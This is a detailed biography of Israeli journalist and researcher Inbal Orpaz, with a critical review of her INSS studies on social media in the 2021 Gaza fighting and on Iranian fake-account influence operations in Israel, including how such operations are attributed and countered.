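# Inbal Orpaz: technology journalist, national security researcher and innovation consultant

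## Career: TheMarker, WeWork, INSS and consulting

Inbal Orpaz is an Israeli innovation consultant who began as a technology journalist at TheMarker, a Hebrew financial daily from the Haaretz group. She then worked at WeWork, the office-sharing company, and later researched social media and national security at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank affiliated with Tel Aviv University. There she and David Siman-Tov, a senior researcher, published a 2021 article on social media during that year's fighting in Gaza and a 2024 study of Iranian influence operations, *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel*.

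Most public information about her positions comes from short notes by organizations that employed, hosted or published her. Such notes are usually right about titles but vague about dates, so several of the dates below are estimates.

### TheMarker and WeWork

The best account of Orpaz's years in journalism is Wenkert (2018), *WeWork Appoints Inbal Orpaz to Help Israeli Startups Expand Globally*, a news item about her move to WeWork. Wenkert reported on 21 January 2018 that she had spent seven years at TheMarker, where she was a senior technology correspondent covering startups and the tech industry and also managed the paper's digital strategy. This suggests that she started there around 2010 or 2011, though Wenkert gives no start date and "seven years" may well be a round number. In 2017 she was on Forbes's "30 Under 30" list for Israel.

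The item ran in CTech, the English-language technology site of Calcalist, which competes with TheMarker for readers. CTech had no obvious reason to flatter a rival's reporter, but the item closely follows a WeWork announcement, which may be the source of the biographical details. Those details are probably still accurate, because a competing newsroom in a small country would notice a wrong job title.

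Orpaz's digital strategy role at TheMarker may have mattered more for her later work than her other role there. Managing a newspaper's digital strategy requires thinking about how stories spread beyond its own pages, and she later researched how content spreads on social networks.

WeWork hired her to lead a new operation for Israeli startups that wanted to expand abroad. The company then rented out shared office space in more than 200 locations across 65 cities, several of them in Israel. Adam Neumann, one of its two founders, was born in Israel, and some of its earliest investors came from Israeli venture capital. Orpaz was to help entrepreneurs who rented desks from WeWork in Israel build relationships with investors, service providers and the media. She had spent seven years as one of the journalists these entrepreneurs wanted to reach.

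In a statement that Wenkert quoted, Orpaz said she had met "hundreds of entrepreneurs" over her career, and that they shared a wish to change the world and the difficulty of building companies that define a new category. She said she was joining WeWork to help members use its international community to find partners and grow faster. The statement is written as a corporate announcement and dates from the start of her job. It is good evidence that she took the post and of what the company wanted from her, but it doesn't show how many startups the operation went on to help or when she left.

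Before becoming a consultant and researcher, Orpaz worked at WeWork, inside the industry she had covered as a reporter. She did roughly the same work for startups there that she later did as an independent adviser. Her later hosts and clients leave the job out of their short biographies of her, which makes it look as if she went straight from reporting to consulting and research.

### Consultant and researcher at once

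The next record of her is a guest talk at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, though its date is unclear. HUJI Innovate's *The New World of Work* (2020), a page from the university's innovation center with a recording of the talk, has 25 March 2020 in its heading, but the center's staff wrote in the text below that they had hosted Orpaz on Sunday 23 May. That date fell on a Saturday in 2020 and a Sunday in 2021, so 2021 is the better guess. This doesn't explain the heading, but someone may have reused an older page or typed the wrong date.

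This matters mainly because the same page helps to date her arrival at INSS. HUJI Innovate introduced her as both a strategic consultant in innovation and startups and a researcher in INSS's Lipkin-Shahak program, named after a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. If the heading is right, she was at INSS by the spring of 2020, but if the weekday is right, the page shows only that she was there by May 2021. Either way, she held both roles at the same time, and she seems to have combined INSS research with consulting from the start.

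In the talk, which was part of her consulting work, Orpaz spoke about how work is changing and what workers need in order to keep up. HUJI Innovate advertised it with three examples of the change: engineers who learn entrepreneurial skills and community-building as part of their training, outside advisers who become full members of an organization's teams, and machines that replace workers. Orpaz discussed new forms of employment and the forces that shape the job market. She also argued that outdated business models hold back change in industries that badly need it. She advised workers above all to develop the ability to learn and renew themselves.

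This is hard to test as a forecast, and by 2020 or 2021 it was common advice on the lecture circuit. The host's summary is too short to show how she supported it, but it does show what she was offering audiences while she was also doing security research, which on the surface had little in common with her lectures.

### Social media in the May 2021 fighting

Her first securely dated work for INSS is *The Unfinished Campaign*, written with Siman-Tov and published on 12 September 2021. It deals with social media during Operation Guardian of the Walls, the Israeli name for the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May of that year. Hamas, the Islamist movement that then ruled Gaza, opened fire on Jerusalem on 10 May, and violence between Jewish and Arab citizens broke out in several Israeli cities around the same time. Orpaz and Siman-Tov wanted to draw lessons for what they called the next digital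 campaign, meaning attempts to change what people believe and feel rather than cyberattacks on computer systems. The campaign was "unfinished" because the posting continued for weeks after the shooting stopped.

They sorted the material by audience into four arenas: the fight between Israel and Hamas, the violence in mixed Israeli cities, opinion in the Arab and Muslim world, and opinion everywhere else. The most interesting part of the article is probably a short passage on measuring whether a post had an effect, because the rest depends on it. In a war one can count the dead and the direct hits on buildings, but there is no comparable measure for a rumor. Likes, shares and views measure exposure, not whether a reader changed their mind, and it is hard to separate the influence of a post from that of the evening news.

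In a few cases the effect was visible anyway. During the fighting, members of dozens of local WhatsApp and Telegram groups shared information about weapons, incited one another and coordinated attacks in the mixed cities, which led to injuries and property damage. In another case, a WhatsApp message falsely warned that Arab citizens of Israel had received texts from Gaza telling them to take shelter before a heavy barrage at seven in the evening. No one found any such texts, and no barrage came at seven. Yet the message spread widely, and false messages about the timing of attacks led some employers to send their staff home early. Orpaz and Siman-Tov could not establish who had started the warning or whether a foreign actor was involved.

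The "desperate Israelis" network is a harder case and illustrates the measurement problem better. Hundreds of Twitter accounts with invented Hebrew names posted messages in Hebrew about planning to leave Israel, and gave false casualty figures. FakeReporter, an Israeli civil-society group that investigates fake accounts and disinformation, mapped some 300 of the accounts, which Twitter then closed. The poor Hebrew gave them away to Israelis, who were apparently not the intended audience. Influencers in the Arab world shared screenshots as proof that Israeli morale was collapsing, and one Facebook post by the Algerian journalist Hafid Derradji got more than 130,000 likes. FakeReporter estimated that about 100 million people in the Arab world had been exposed to such posts on Facebook alone.

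That last number deserves some caution. It comes from a group whose work is to raise the alarm about such networks, and it estimates exposure, which Orpaz and Siman-Tov had warned against reading as influence. Consistent with that warning, they wrote that one may wonder what effect the network had, "if anything", and concluded only that it had strengthened the image of Hamas among Arab audiences. That is plausible, but they did not measure it either. The case does establish that operators can write in one language for readers of another, and that the clumsy wording that gives them away to native speakers does not hurt them with their intended audience.

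Orpaz and Siman-Tov recorded falsehoods on both sides. Ofir Gendelman, the Israeli prime minister's spokesman in Arabic, shared videos supposedly of the fighting in Gaza that were older and in some cases came from elsewhere. Osnat Mark, a former member of the Israeli parliament, illustrated a post about the violence in the city of Lod with a photograph of a synagogue desecrated in Jerusalem in 2019. On the other side, a picture supposedly of a girl injured by Israeli phosphorus showed a girl in Afghanistan after a Taliban attack. The Israeli public broadcaster presented 2012 footage of a Hamas missile strike as new and had to correct itself. Almost all of these are real images with false captions. Such fakes take no skill to produce, and the two thought them fairly easy to detect, which is why they emphasized teaching the public and journalists to check.

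Their main claim is that the usual imbalance of power between Israel and Hamas is reversed online, which they called "reversed asymmetry". Israel has the stronger army, but Hamas and its supporters have the larger audience, partly because they post in Arabic and English, while few people read Hebrew. On TikTok, videos with the hashtag #gazaunderattack drew more than 325 million views during the fighting, compared with 20 million for #israelunderattack. On Twitter, according to Israeli army figures reproduced in the INSS article, there were some 2,000 pro-Israel tweets an hour, compared with 50,000 from "Hamas and activists in the Gaza Strip".

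The gap in volume is large enough that it would remain even if the counts were well off, but its interpretation is less certain. The army based its figure of 50,000 on hashtags that included #FreePalestine and #SheikhJarrah, the latter named after a Jerusalem neighborhood where Palestinian families faced eviction. People all over the world used those tags, and most of them had no connection with Hamas or Gaza. Counting them as one side's output assumes an organized campaign where there may have been many separate opinions. Near the end of their article, Orpaz and Siman-Tov asked whether the sharing of pro-Hamas content was an authentic expression of attitudes or the work of professionals who had planted it. They said that it is often impossible to tell, but did not apply this doubt to the army's number.

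Orpaz and Siman-Tov were more careful about antisemitism. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organization that monitors antisemitism, had reported a 75 percent rise in physical attacks on Jews in the United States compared with the two weeks before the fighting. A British counterpart reported a 500 percent rise in antisemitic attacks in the United Kingdom. Many Jewish activists blamed online incitement. Orpaz and Siman-Tov repeated this claim but cautioned that a causal link between online incitement and physical violence is difficult to establish. The war itself, which people also followed on television, could have caused the same rise.

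They complained that no Israeli authority was responsible for monitoring social media threats from inside and outside the country together, a gap that volunteer groups partly filled. In their judgment, the police and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had done "too little, too late" when they began blocking accounts in the mixed cities. They recommended lessons in digital literacy, legislation allowing the authorities to intervene to prevent violence, and standing procedures with the platforms for removing incitement quickly. They acknowledged that a national monitoring body would be in tension with free speech and privacy, but did not say what limits they would place on it.

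They also proposed that Israel plan defense and offense on social media together, and build a store of reliable data for supporters at home and abroad who argue its case. This is normal for a national security institute, but it makes the article advice to one party in a conflict as well as a study of disinformation, and readers should consider its choice of examples with that in mind. A state that campaigns for its own cause while deciding which foreign campaigns are illegitimate will have trouble persuading others that it applies a single standard, and the article offers no solution to that problem.

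Orpaz and Siman-Tov used a method close to journalism. They compiled news reports, individual posts, screenshots, figures from the army and the foreign ministry, and the findings of groups such as FakeReporter, rather than collecting their own dataset. Two footnotes cite reports in TheMarker, Orpaz's former newspaper. This method was reasonable for a survey written within four months of the events, and it makes most of the individual cases easy to check. It gives much less support to general claims about how much social media influenced people.

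### Consulting since INSS

By November 2024 Orpaz had left the institute. In the author note to their study of Iranian operations, Orpaz and Siman-Tov describe her as a strategic innovation consultant who "was a visiting researcher" at INSS. The past tense is the only sign of when the position ended, so she left sometime between September 2021 and November 2024. The study covers events up to the end of 2022, so she may have done much of the work while still at INSS, though this is a guess.

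Her most recent known client is Grove Ventures, an Israeli venture capital firm. According to *My Journey*, an undated profile by the firm that was online in April 2026, she works with its marketing team on content and marketing strategy, "to shape narratives and amplify the firm's voice". For this client at least, her work as a strategic innovation consultant consists of deciding what the firm should say in public and how. This is a common move for a former business reporter.

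She also gives lectures, including "Lessons That Can Be Learned from the Startup Nation", named after a popular nickname for Israel's technology sector. She runs workshops on working with the media for entrepreneurs, corporate teams and accelerators, which are short programs that prepare young companies for investors. In these workshops, she continues independently the work WeWork hired her to do in 2018.

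The profile is promotional, and a statement in it is more credible the more the firm would lose if it were false. The collaboration is almost certain, since a firm has no reason to invent a consultant, but its starting date is unknown. The claim that she has interviewed and worked with "hundreds" of entrepreneurs, investors and executives is less certain. It echoes her own statement from 2018 and probably comes from her, so the two do not confirm each other. The number is plausible, though, for a reporter with seven years on the technology beat.

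Grove's partners often speak about technology policy and AI, but their views are not necessarily Orpaz's. CTech's *Grove Ventures* includes a December 2025 column by Lior Handelsman, a general partner, who wanted Israel to build its own version of the Genesis Mission, the American government's program for using AI in science. In January 2026 the managing partner, Renana Ashkenazi, took part in the site's survey of venture capital firms, which ran under a headline about investors' obsession with the "AI Brain" and their neglect of the "AI Body". Orpaz's own research deals with AI more narrowly. She and Siman-Tov list easier access to generative AI among the main recent changes in how operators run influence campaigns.

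## The 2024 study of Iranian influence operations in Israel

Orpaz and Siman-Tov published the study on 13 November 2024 through INSS and an institute for intelligence methodology where Siman-Tov is deputy head. It covers fake accounts that posted as Israelis but operated from abroad, from 2020 to the end of 2022. This is a narrower subject than that of the 2021 article, but a longer period than the few weeks of war the article dealt with. They describe the study as the first in-depth one of foreign interference operations in Israel.

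They asked how such operations work, how an investigator can link a suspicious account to a foreign operator, what can be learned from the reactions of platforms and government, and how the operations affect national security, democracy and social resilience. They used Meta's definition of an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to manipulate or disrupt public debate for a strategic goal. Foreign interference is such an effort run from outside the country.

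The researchers worked mostly from static screenshots. They could not run statistics on posting patterns or analyze the language at scale because the platforms had already removed much of the content. They called the result "an analogue study in a digital world". The study is a collection of cases that draws heavily on earlier findings by Facebook, FakeReporter and journalists, so each case is about as reliable as the investigation behind it.

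### The cases

From 2020, large crowds demonstrated against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu outside his residence on Balfour Street in Jerusalem. Orpaz and Siman-Tov count at least five operations that posed as protest groups from these demonstrations, such as the Black Flags, a genuine movement. Facebook discovered the earliest operation and announced in its *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) that it had removed 12 Facebook accounts, 2 pages and 307 Instagram accounts. It linked them to people associated with EITRC, an IT company in Tehran. About 1,100 accounts followed the pages and about 9,500 people followed the Instagram accounts. Facebook considered the operation to be at an early stage of building an audience.

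The fake accounts were crudely made. Ronzaud, Hubert and Nimmo (2020), in *Capture the Flag*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, described a batch of profile pictures that still had the Getty Images watermark. Other accounts combined Hebrew names with photographs of women in hijab, and a dozen used the names Leah and Ori. One account gave PayPal details for donations.

A more patient operation began in late 2020. In November its operators bought three web addresses that resembled the real movement's and set up a website and about ten social media accounts. In December activists began reporting a suspicious person who had joined their WhatsApp groups and was privately asking members for photographs of the demonstrations. The operators then posted such photographs on their website. When the Israeli broadcaster Kan exposed them in March 2021, they responded with a video on Telegram.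 Facebook and Twitter closed the accounts, but one website and the Telegram channel were still running when Orpaz and Siman-Tov wrote their study.

Press reports from July 2021 describe what is probably the same effort or a closely related one. One of its Telegram channels had 7,000 followers when Netanyahu left office that June, according to *Iranian Disinformation Effort Went Small to Stay Under Big Tech's Radar* (Frenkel, 2021). The activists took weeks or months to become suspicious, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian agents infiltrated anti-Netanyahu protests* (2021). The agents' poor grammar and their reluctance to meet or talk on the phone gave them away. The Shin Bet opened its own investigation after FakeReporter told it about the campaign.

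ADUK, a fake news service on Facebook, Twitter and Telegram, targeted right-wing ultra-Orthodox Jews, at the other end of Israeli politics. Its name was a Hebrew acronym that also means "devout". Its operators copied most of their Telegram posts from real ultra-Orthodox users, attacked the police, called the army incompetent and published Sabbath times every week. The Telegram channel had 770 followers on 20 March 2022 and published more than 600 posts that month. The BBC's *Iran accused of sowing Israel discontent with fake Jewish Facebook group* adds that the operators invented a bakery in an ultra-Orthodox town and used stolen photographs of a Russian Jewish man who had died in 2017 for their administrator, "Ariel Levi". That profile had almost 3,000 friends on Facebook.

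Orpaz and Siman-Tov write in their main text that FakeReporter exposed ADUK on 3 February 2021, but their footnotes date both FakeReporter's post and the BBC story to 3 February 2022. The 2022 date is correct. Iran International's *Twitter, Facebook Block Iranian Disinformation Network* (2022) covered the exposure on that day, and FakeReporter's head, Achiya Schatz, told the BBC that the network had emerged after the violence of May 2021. The busiest month on ADUK's Telegram channel, March 2022, therefore came one month after the exposure rather than thirteen. The operators lost their Facebook and Twitter accounts because of the exposure, but it apparently did not slow them down on Telegram.

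From July to December 2021, about ten fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter posed as supporters of Netanyahu, by then leader of the opposition, and attacked the new prime minister, Naftali Bennett. They joined some 90 Facebook groups. The television station Channel 12 counted 92, of which 50 were aligned with Netanyahu's party, Likud, and nine opposed him, according to The New Arab's *'Iran cyber-op' using fake social media profiles 'coming to destroy Israel'*. The operators also obtained activists' phone numbers. Their invitation to a demonstration in September 2021 mixed pictures from the fake profiles with pictures of real activists, and real activists shared it in Likud groups. Orly Lev, a Netanyahu supporter, shared one account's call for a rally against Bennett, but became wary when the account suggested that she would be paid for organizing it.

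The remaining cases concern the election of 1 November 2022. On 2 August someone opened at least 40 Twitter accounts using photographs of men who worked for the real estate company RE/MAX. For six weeks the accounts posted copied jokes and caricatures. On 14 September, the day before parties had to submit their candidate lists, the accounts began calling for a split in Religious Zionism, a far-right alliance. Twitter removed them on 19 October, a day after FakeReporter reported them.

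Another operation tried to keep voters at home. Its operators opened hundreds of Twitter accounts on 17 October and left them silent until 28 October. The accounts then posted thousands of tweets calling for an election boycott, posing mainly as Netanyahu's opponents. Several hundred more, opened on 22 October, took over on election day and posted partly in Arabic. After the vote, about 15 accounts alleged fraud and called for a protest outside the Prime Minister's Office. More than a thousand fake accounts followed these accounts, apparently to make them look credible.

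### Fake, foreign, Iranian

The study is most useful on attribution, or establishing who is behind an account. Orpaz and Siman-Tov distinguish three questions that journalists often treat as one: whether an account is fake, whether its operator is abroad, and whether the operator is Iranian.

Signs of a fake account include a stolen or AI-generated profile picture, text copied from real users, identical replies, usernames with a fixed pattern, membership in many political groups and posting at set hours. The study stresses that no single sign is enough. Even all of them together do not establish the operator's nationality, since an Israeli campaign consultant could produce every one. Facebook's *March 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), for example, records that the company removed both a small Iranian network aimed at Israel and 37 accounts and 20 pages that people in Israel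 were using to mislead other Israelis that month.

Orpaz and Siman-Tov distinguish foreign operators from local ones mainly by language and location. They list mistakes in Hebrew, question marks that face the wrong way, a clock that differs from Israel's, phone numbers without the Israeli prefix, and confirmation from a platform that the accounts operate from abroad. These signs are sensible, but they also list inflammatory content and the resources to run several platforms over a long period, which are much weaker signs because Israeli parties have plenty of both. Foreign operators can also appear poorly resourced. The Black Flags network, which Facebook traced to Tehran, left watermarks on its profile pictures.

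For Iran in particular, they want stronger evidence. This can be a device set to Persian or Iran's time zone, confirmation from a platform, or errors that linguistic analysis has shown to be typical of Persian speakers.

The WhatsApp contact of December 2020 is the best case to examine because the operator left four clues of very different strength. The person wrote broken Hebrew, which makes a native Israeli unlikely but rules out almost nobody else. The question marks were reversed (؟). Orpaz and Siman-Tov call this typical of Persian when they describe the case, but in their list of signs they attribute it, more accurately, to Arabic or Persian keyboards. By itself, it would fit a Palestinian or an Iraqi as well as an Iranian.

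The third clue was a phone interface in Persian, visible in screenshots the person sent. This greatly narrows the likely origins, but not to Iran alone. In its October 2020 report, Facebook described a network run by people in Iran and Afghanistan, where many people speak a variety of Persian. In March 2021, it described another network, which an exiled Iranian opposition group ran from Albania.

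The person's local time was an hour and a half ahead of Israel's. This matches Iran in winter, when Israel is two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time and Iran is three and a half. No other country uses Iran's standard time. The difference rules out Afghanistan and Albania, since a phone in Afghanistan would have been two and a half hours ahead of Israel, and one in Albania an hour behind.

Together, the clues make Iran by far the most likely location. Someone could have changed the language and clock on a phone to frame Iran, but that would be a lot of trouble for a private chat about protest photographs, and this person was trying to pass as an Israeli.

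The technical evidence does not show who employed the person, and the step from Iran to the Iranian state is the weakest in the study. Facebook linked the Black Flags network to people associated with an IT company. In the same report it linked a different network to people associated with the Iranian government, so the difference in wording was presumably deliberate. Orpaz and Siman-Tov infer state involvement from the effort the operations required. They are probably right, if only because it is hard to see who else in Tehran would want to run an ultra-Orthodox news service, but this is an argument from motive.

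### Did the operators favor a camp?

The main finding is that the operators favored no group or agenda in Israeli society and wanted to deepen its divisions. Orpaz and Siman-Tov base this conclusion on the variety of issues the accounts took up. Each operation was partisan when taken alone, so the finding depends on whether the same people worked on opposite sides and on how good the evidence of Iranian origin is in each case.

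| Operation | Posed as | Worked against | Published evidence for Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Flags network, 2020 | Protesters against Netanyahu | Netanyahu | Facebook's link to a Tehran company |
| WhatsApp contact and website, 2020–2021 | Protesters against Netanyahu | Netanyahu | Persian interface, Iranian time |
| ADUK, 2021–2022 | Right-wing ultra-Orthodox Jews | Bennett, the police, Arabs | Facebook's confirmation to the BBC |
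| Accounts in Likud groups, 2021 | Supporters of Netanyahu | Bennett | Nothing conclusive |
| Religious Zionism accounts, 2022 | Ordinary Israelis | A far-right alliance | None |
| Boycott accounts, 2022 | Mainly opponents of Netanyahu | Voter turnout | None |
| Fraud accounts, 2022 | Israelis disputing the result | Trust in the election | None |

The best support for the finding comes from Facebook statements that Orpaz and Siman-Tov use only in part. In March 2021 Facebook removed 29 accounts, two pages, one group and 10 Instagram accounts, and said that the people behind an operation it had disrupted in October 2020 were trying to rebuild. Almost a year later it told the BBC that ADUK was another attempt to return after the March removal. If both statements are correct, the same operators posed first as protesters against Netanyahu and then as ultra-Orthodox nationalists, which loyalty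 to an Israeli camp cannot easily explain.

In October 2020, Facebook removed two Iranian networks that targeted Israel, and in March it did not specify which of them had returned. The Black Flags network is the better fit because Israel was its primary target, while the other network targeted both Israel and the United States.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the operators opposed whoever was in power. They attacked Netanyahu while he was prime minister and Bennett once he had replaced him. All the cases with good evidence of Iranian origin fit this explanation as well as they fit the study's, and a hostile state has an obvious interest in weakening the sitting Israeli government. The election operations could help decide between the two explanations, because a split in Religious Zionism would have hurt the opposition at the time, but nobody has published evidence that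 Iran ran them. In *Deplatforming Disinformation Accounts on Twitter* (2022), the New Israel Fund, which finances FakeReporter, attributes the Religious Zionism accounts only to "overseas organizations". Orpaz and Siman-Tov themselves mention evidence that actors other than Iran were involved in some of the operations they studied.

The history of the Black Flags network also complicates the finding. According to Ronzaud and colleagues, the accounts began in late 2019 by criticizing Saudi Arabia in Arabic. In January 2020 they turned to criticizing the United States, which had just killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. They took up Israel's handling of COVID-19 in February and the Black Flags only in July. So the operators did have an agenda, which was Iran's, and the Israeli protesters were the latest subject that suited it. Changing subjects so often also made it hard to build an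 audience, since people who followed the accounts for posts about Saudi Arabia had little reason to stay for Israeli politics in Hebrew.

Recorded Future's *Iran-Aligned Emerald Divide Influence Campaign Evolves to Exploit Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2024) describes a campaign that the study does not include. The campaign, probably aligned with Iran, began in 2021. Its operators ran fake accounts that supported LGBTQ rights and attacked the ultra-Orthodox. They also ran accounts for fake rabbis who condemned LGBTQ people, then used the first set of accounts to criticize the rabbis' posts. Opposition to the government does not explain this, because the operators were supplying both sides of a quarrel between citizens.

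Israeli officials reached a similar view. The Shin Bet said in June 2023 that Iranian activity aimed to widen rifts "over the entire political spectrum". *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), by the State Comptroller of Israel, lists political instability and weaker social cohesion as the goals of efforts led mainly by Iran. The study's finding is therefore probably right about Iran's operations as a whole, though weakening the government at the time may well have been a goal too.

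The study's reasoning is partly circular. Orpaz and Siman-Tov count divisive content among the signs that an account is foreign, and then conclude that foreign accounts spread divisive content. A foreign account that blandly promoted one politician for years would have been less likely to meet their criteria. This weakens the finding for all cases except those that Facebook attributed, presumably from its own technical data.

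### Limits

Orpaz and Siman-Tov say that outsiders can prove little, a limit they call the "glass ceiling" of civil society. Platforms can see the internet addresses, email addresses and phone numbers behind an account, but researchers cannot. Without help from a platform or a security agency, they could not be certain that most of the accounts belonged to a foreign operation, except where someone had communicated directly with the operators. Their statement that Iran was behind most of the operations is therefore an inference, as they acknowledge, and it is firmer for 2020 and 2021 than for the election.

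As in their 2021 article, they found impact hard to measure. Most of the operations drew little response from Israelis. Their most striking example of an effect dates from 2020, when a senior police officer read out on television a call for violence against the police from a fake account posing as a protest organization, but they do not establish that Iran ran the account. They also write that ADUK had no significant influence on the Israeli public. Their evidence was its low follower count, which is not enough to support that claim when they could not measure influence.

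The evidence that audiences were small is mixed. ADUK had only 770 Telegram followers, but the channel against Netanyahu had 7,000. The New Arab reported Channel 12's calculation that more than a million people could have seen the posts in the 92 Facebook groups, although the actual readership was surely far smaller. Some of the harm doesn't depend on audience size. An operator who chats privately with a few activists can collect phone numbers and photographs of demonstrators. Orpaz and Siman-Tov regard this as a security risk in itself, because the Israelis involved do not know whom they are helping.

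The study covers only operations that posted in Hebrew, though some also used Arabic or English. It leaves out campaigns aimed at Israelis in Arabic, Russian or Amharic, and does not examine TikTok or LinkedIn. Arabic is the most serious omission, since Arab citizens are about a fifth of the population and ADUK's operators tried to exploit tensions between Jews and Arabs, among other divisions.

Orpaz and Siman-Tov's sample could include an operation only after someone had exposed it, a further limitation they do not discuss. The campaign that Recorded Future described was active for well over a year of the period they studied, since its first known account dates from August 2021, but FakeReporter and the newspaper Haaretz exposed it only in December 2023. Schatz has said, in remarks carried by The Jerusalem Post, that FakeReporter exposed more than 50 foreign operations in three years, while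 the study covers about ten. Those three years probably extend beyond 2022, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the study clearly covers only a small selection of operations.

The study's sample is unlikely to be random. Activists caught the WhatsApp agents partly because of their bad Hebrew, so an operator who wrote Hebrew well was more likely to escape notice and be left out of the study. The broken grammar and small audiences that Orpaz and Siman-Tov describe may be typical of Iranian operations, or only of the ones that Israelis caught.

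## The study's policy proposals and the evidence since

Orpaz and Siman-Tov conclude that no single Israeli body systematically studied foreign interference on social networks. The Shin Bet was formally responsible, but in July 2022 Siman-Tov and two colleagues had written in INSS's *Cyber Challenges and Foreign Influence in the Upcoming Knesset Elections* that the service was "largely inactive in public social media areas". A former head of the National Cyber Directorate, which protects computer systems, had said that content was not his agency's concern.

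Orpaz and Siman-Tov give understandable reasons for the Shin Bet's absence. A security service in a democracy has to be most careful with political argument among citizens, and the service often can't tell whether a suspicious account is foreign. Intelligence officers also prefer to work covertly. For these reasons, they see an advantage in having civilians report suspicious accounts.

The study proposes a dedicated research body that would both track how operators' methods change over time and get accounts removed. The Shin Bet would work on the problem continuously, not just around elections. New laws would ban the trade in fake accounts and require platforms to find and remove them and to give Israelis a direct channel for complaints. Schools would teach pupils to recognize fake accounts, and a government digital unit would teach adults.

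The complaints channel is the easiest of these to defend, because nobody has to decide who is foreign. At the other extreme, Orpaz and Siman-Tov want the state to supervise and restrict the platforms' algorithms and business models while preserving users' freedom of expression. They give this proposal one sentence and don't explain how it would work.

### Whether to expose an operation

Orpaz and Siman-Tov generally favor publicizing operations, because people who have heard of fake accounts are more skeptical of them and report more of them. But news coverage also shows the operators that they have had an effect, and Israeli politicians can use an exposed operation against each other, which deepens divisions as the operators intended. Orpaz and Siman-Tov would therefore delay publication when it endangers national security or when researchers could learn more by watching. A forum of soldiers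 and civilians would advise on such cases.

There is little evidence to settle this. ADUK's busiest month on Telegram followed its exposure, which fits the worry about rewarding operators, but its operators may simply have moved their work there from Facebook and Twitter. The Shin Bet favors publicity where possible, partly because it encourages the public to expose further campaigns, according to the full Hebrew text of the State Comptroller of Israel's 2026 audit, *ההתמודדות הלאומית עם השפעה זרה במרחב הדיגיטלי*. The Comptroller also warns that official statements can spread an operation's messages further, and wants rules for when to make such statements.

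Siman-Tov has since argued more strongly against exposure. In *A Conceptual Failure* (2026), he and Ofer Fridman, a lecturer at King's College London, wrote that interference campaigns achieve their objective, "more often than not", only after someone has exposed and labeled them. If so, publicizing them is usually a mistake. Yet they also complain that secrecy keeps intelligence agencies from exposing operations quickly and widely enough. They offer no cases to support "more often than not", and nobody has measured the effect. Whether exposure helps or harms probably depends on how large an audience the campaign already has. A television report about an account with a few hundred followers gives it an audience it could not have found on its own, whereas a warning about a group with thousands of Israeli members reaches people who are already in it.

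### Removal requests and the Adalah case

The Justice Ministry's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove content. Security agencies and ministries send it posts and accounts, as it does not search for content itself. Its staff check whether the content breaks both Israeli law and the platform's rules, then weigh its severity and likely reach against freedom of expression. If they decide to go ahead, they report the content to the platform, which makes the final decision. The state uses this "voluntary" route mainly when it cannot prosecute the author, who may be anonymous or abroad.

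The argument for the unit is that it acts quickly, while a criminal case against an unknown person in Tehran would achieve nothing. Critics object that a request from a state prosecutor is not the same as an ordinary user's complaint, and that the author gets no hearing. Adalah, a legal center for the rights of Arab citizens of Israel, took the unit to the High Court. The court called its work "essential to the immediate preservation of national security and social order", but saw a difficulty in the fact that no legislation explicitly authorized it. Orpaz and Siman-Tov report that the judges recommended putting such authority into law.

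The scale of the work has since changed. Security agencies sent the unit just over 4,000 requests in 2020, which was 94 percent of the total. The Comptroller gives these later figures for requests from all official sources and on all subjects:

| Period | Requests to the unit | Passed on to platforms | Led to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,600 | 7,300 | 6,000 |
| 2022 | 38,500 | 28,000 | 23,900 |
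| 2023 | 80,000 | 54,300 | 46,600 |
| January–September 2024 | 106,700 | 73,300 | 55,000 |

The war that began in October 2023 explains part of the increase, but a gap in legal authority matters more at 100,000 requests than at 4,000. The unit does not count foreign interference separately and has sometimes filed it under "other" or under terrorist activity, so the figures don't show how often platforms agree to remove foreign influence campaigns.

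The unit's procedure is poorly suited to foreign interference because much of that interference is legal speech. The Comptroller gives the example of a call to attend a lawful demonstration, which is legitimate from an Israeli but not from a foreign agent posing as one. The case for removal then depends on the author's identity, which is the hardest thing to establish. In 2022 the unit told the Central Elections Committee that when it could not identify the source of a threat, it would presume the source was Israeli, and senior prosecutors would decide.

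Orpaz and Siman-Tov recommend nearly the opposite, which is to remove any coordinated inauthentic activity suspected to be foreign, whatever its message or impact. They acknowledge that outsiders can usually only suspect that activity is foreign, not prove it. The unit's presumption is the better rule for a state body, because silencing real Israelis during an election is worse than leaving up a fake account that few people read. The study's rule makes more sense for platforms, since some of them ban networks of fake accounts whoever runs them and so don't need to establish nationality first.

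### What generative AI changes

Orpaz and Siman-Tov warned that generative AI would make some of the signs of foreign activity they had identified, such as bad Hebrew and stolen photographs, useless. A language model can write fluent Hebrew, and an image generator can produce a face that appears nowhere else online, so a search for the original photograph finds nothing. In 2022, more than two-thirds of the coordinated inauthentic operations on Meta's platforms already used profile photos made with GANs, an earlier kind of image generator.

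The signs most likely to disappear are those in the text and pictures. They include Hebrew mistakes, errors typical of Persian speakers, stolen photos, posts copied from real users, and identical replies, since a model can word the same message in many ways. Reversed question marks should disappear from generated text, but may return when an operator types a private message by hand in a hurry.

Signs of the operators' location and working habits should last longer. A foreign phone number, or a screenshot showing Iran's time zone or a Persian interface, can still expose an operator. Fake accounts will still tend to follow one another and join the same political groups. Regular posting hours are a weaker sign, because software can vary them. Platforms' account data do not depend on language, though operators can disguise their location.

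AI therefore damages the evidence that volunteers can see more than the evidence that only platforms have, which makes the study's proposals for data sharing more important. AI also weakens the case for the proposed software to detect foreign writers' mistakes in Hebrew, which might soon catch only the least capable operators. The database of posts that Orpaz and Siman-Tov also want would stay useful longer, because researchers could search it for patterns of coordination.

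So far the disguise has improved less than they feared, or at least less visibly. A 2024 Microsoft assessment that the Comptroller reproduces rated Iran's use of AI as low in text, audio and video, and low to medium in images. Civil society groups told the auditors, who worked from July 2024 to January 2026, that they still looked for language mistakes and time differences. The warning may have been early, or these groups may still catch mainly careless operators. A December 2024 document by several Israeli agencies suggests the second, because a preliminary check had found foreign users under deep cover, some with thousands of followers.

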